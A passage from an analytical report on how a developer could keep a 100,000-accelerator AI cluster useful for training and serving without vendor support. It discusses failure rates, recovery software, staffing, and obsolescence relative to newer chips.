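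Short interruptions would reduce the cluster's output more than dead hardware would, because one failure normally stops the whole job. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first link failure in less than half an hour, even if each network link between a server and a switch lasted five years on average. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, quotes an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes from all causes at the 100,000-GPU scale.

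Restarting such a large job took Meta up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44 percent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues divided the job among groups of accelerators that each train on different data. When an accelerator fails, its group restarts while the others continue. This cut lost time to 3 minutes per failure and raised useful time to 80 percent. The engineers measured the method's effect on the model's quality on only 256 GPUs, so it still needs testing at full scale.

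An owner that adopted this method would almost double its useful computing time, far more than it could gain from any affordable pool of spares. The developer would keep this gain if its vendors withdrew, because the improvement is entirely in software it controls. But it would need engineers who could keep that software working with drivers that no longer get updates.

The owner would also need enough people to watch the job. The American developer Reflection kept two people on call at all times during the training runs for its Beam model, which lasted several weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They wrote every failure and fix in a shared logbook so that the next shift could look it up. A few years of such records would be some of the best repair advice available to an owner without vendor support.

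### Serving models on a shrinking cluster

A shrinking cluster is better suited to serving a model (running it to answer users' requests) than to training one, because the owner can run many separate copies of the model. According to *LUMEN* (2026), when a group of accelerators running one copy fails, the cluster loses that group's capacity until it reloads the model, while the other groups continue to answer requests.

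Most failures in serving don't damage the hardware. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on one cluster, or about 46 a day. Half of the restarts took less than 3.5 minutes. Faults that required the operator to reset an accelerator, or that damaged data in its memory, were rare. An owner could handle nearly all these restarts without spare parts.

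When an accelerator fails, software can sometimes work around it. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a system that continues to serve a model on the server's remaining accelerators, and reports tests on H100s with simulated failures. With software like this, an owner could keep using a server with seven working accelerators instead of stripping it for parts.

The largest models are harder to protect because one copy may need hundreds of accelerators. Li and colleagues, who work at Huawei, give the example of DeepSeek V3, which needed at least 320 for the part of the system that generates answers. Huawei's system can remove a failed chip from such a group and keep running. Recovery took about 10 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart. If the failed chip held parts of the model that no other chip had, the model could run without them, and losing 1 part in 32 barely affected its accuracy.

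Suppose the owner of 100,000 accelerators used them all to run DeepSeek V3 in groups of 320. The owner could run 312 copies at first and about 238 after three years of 9 percent annual losses. If the number of users stayed the same, answers would get slower at busy times, but the service would not suddenly stop. A company whose traffic was doubling every year would run out of capacity long before its hardware wore out.

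### When newer chips matter more than failures

Accelerators lose their competitive value much faster than they fail. According to figures from Jouppi and colleagues, the peak speed of a single Google training TPU on 16-bit numbers rose 50-fold from 2017 to 2025, or about 63 percent a year. At that pace, speed doubles about every 17 months. A cluster that loses 9 percent of its accelerators a year takes more than five times as long to lose half of them.

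Suppose a developer loses its vendors in January 2027, and a rival buys the same number of new accelerators in January 2030. If accelerators continue to improve at Google's pace, the rival's will each be about 4.3 times as fast. The developer's cluster would have 23 percent of the rival's computing power if none of its accelerators failed, and 18 percent if it lost 9 percent of them a year. Most of the gap comes from the developer being unable to buy newer accelerators, rather than from failures.

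TPUs also improved about 30-fold in performance per watt over the same eight years. At that rate, new chips would do about 3.6 times as much work with the same power after three years. The developer could keep running the old cluster, but would pay much more for electricity per calculation than with new chips. An owner short of power might normally replace working accelerators for that reason alone.

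Newer models may also use number formats that old accelerators don't support. Reflection ran its Beam model in Nvidia's 4-bit format for tests on long documents. An H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it would have to convert the numbers first and would gain less speed from the format. Bigger changes in model design aren't always a problem. Google kept the basic design of its 2017 TPU through all five generations, although the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was published only later that year.

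An old cluster can still do the same kinds of work it did when it was new. If 76,000 H100s remained after three years, they could repeat Meta's Llama 3.1 training run in about 12 days at the same efficiency. The cluster could remain useful for five years or longer to a developer serving its existing models or training others of a similar size, if chips didn't fail faster as they wore out. But a developer trying to train the world's most capable models would probably fall behind within one or two generations of chips, even if all its accelerators still worked.
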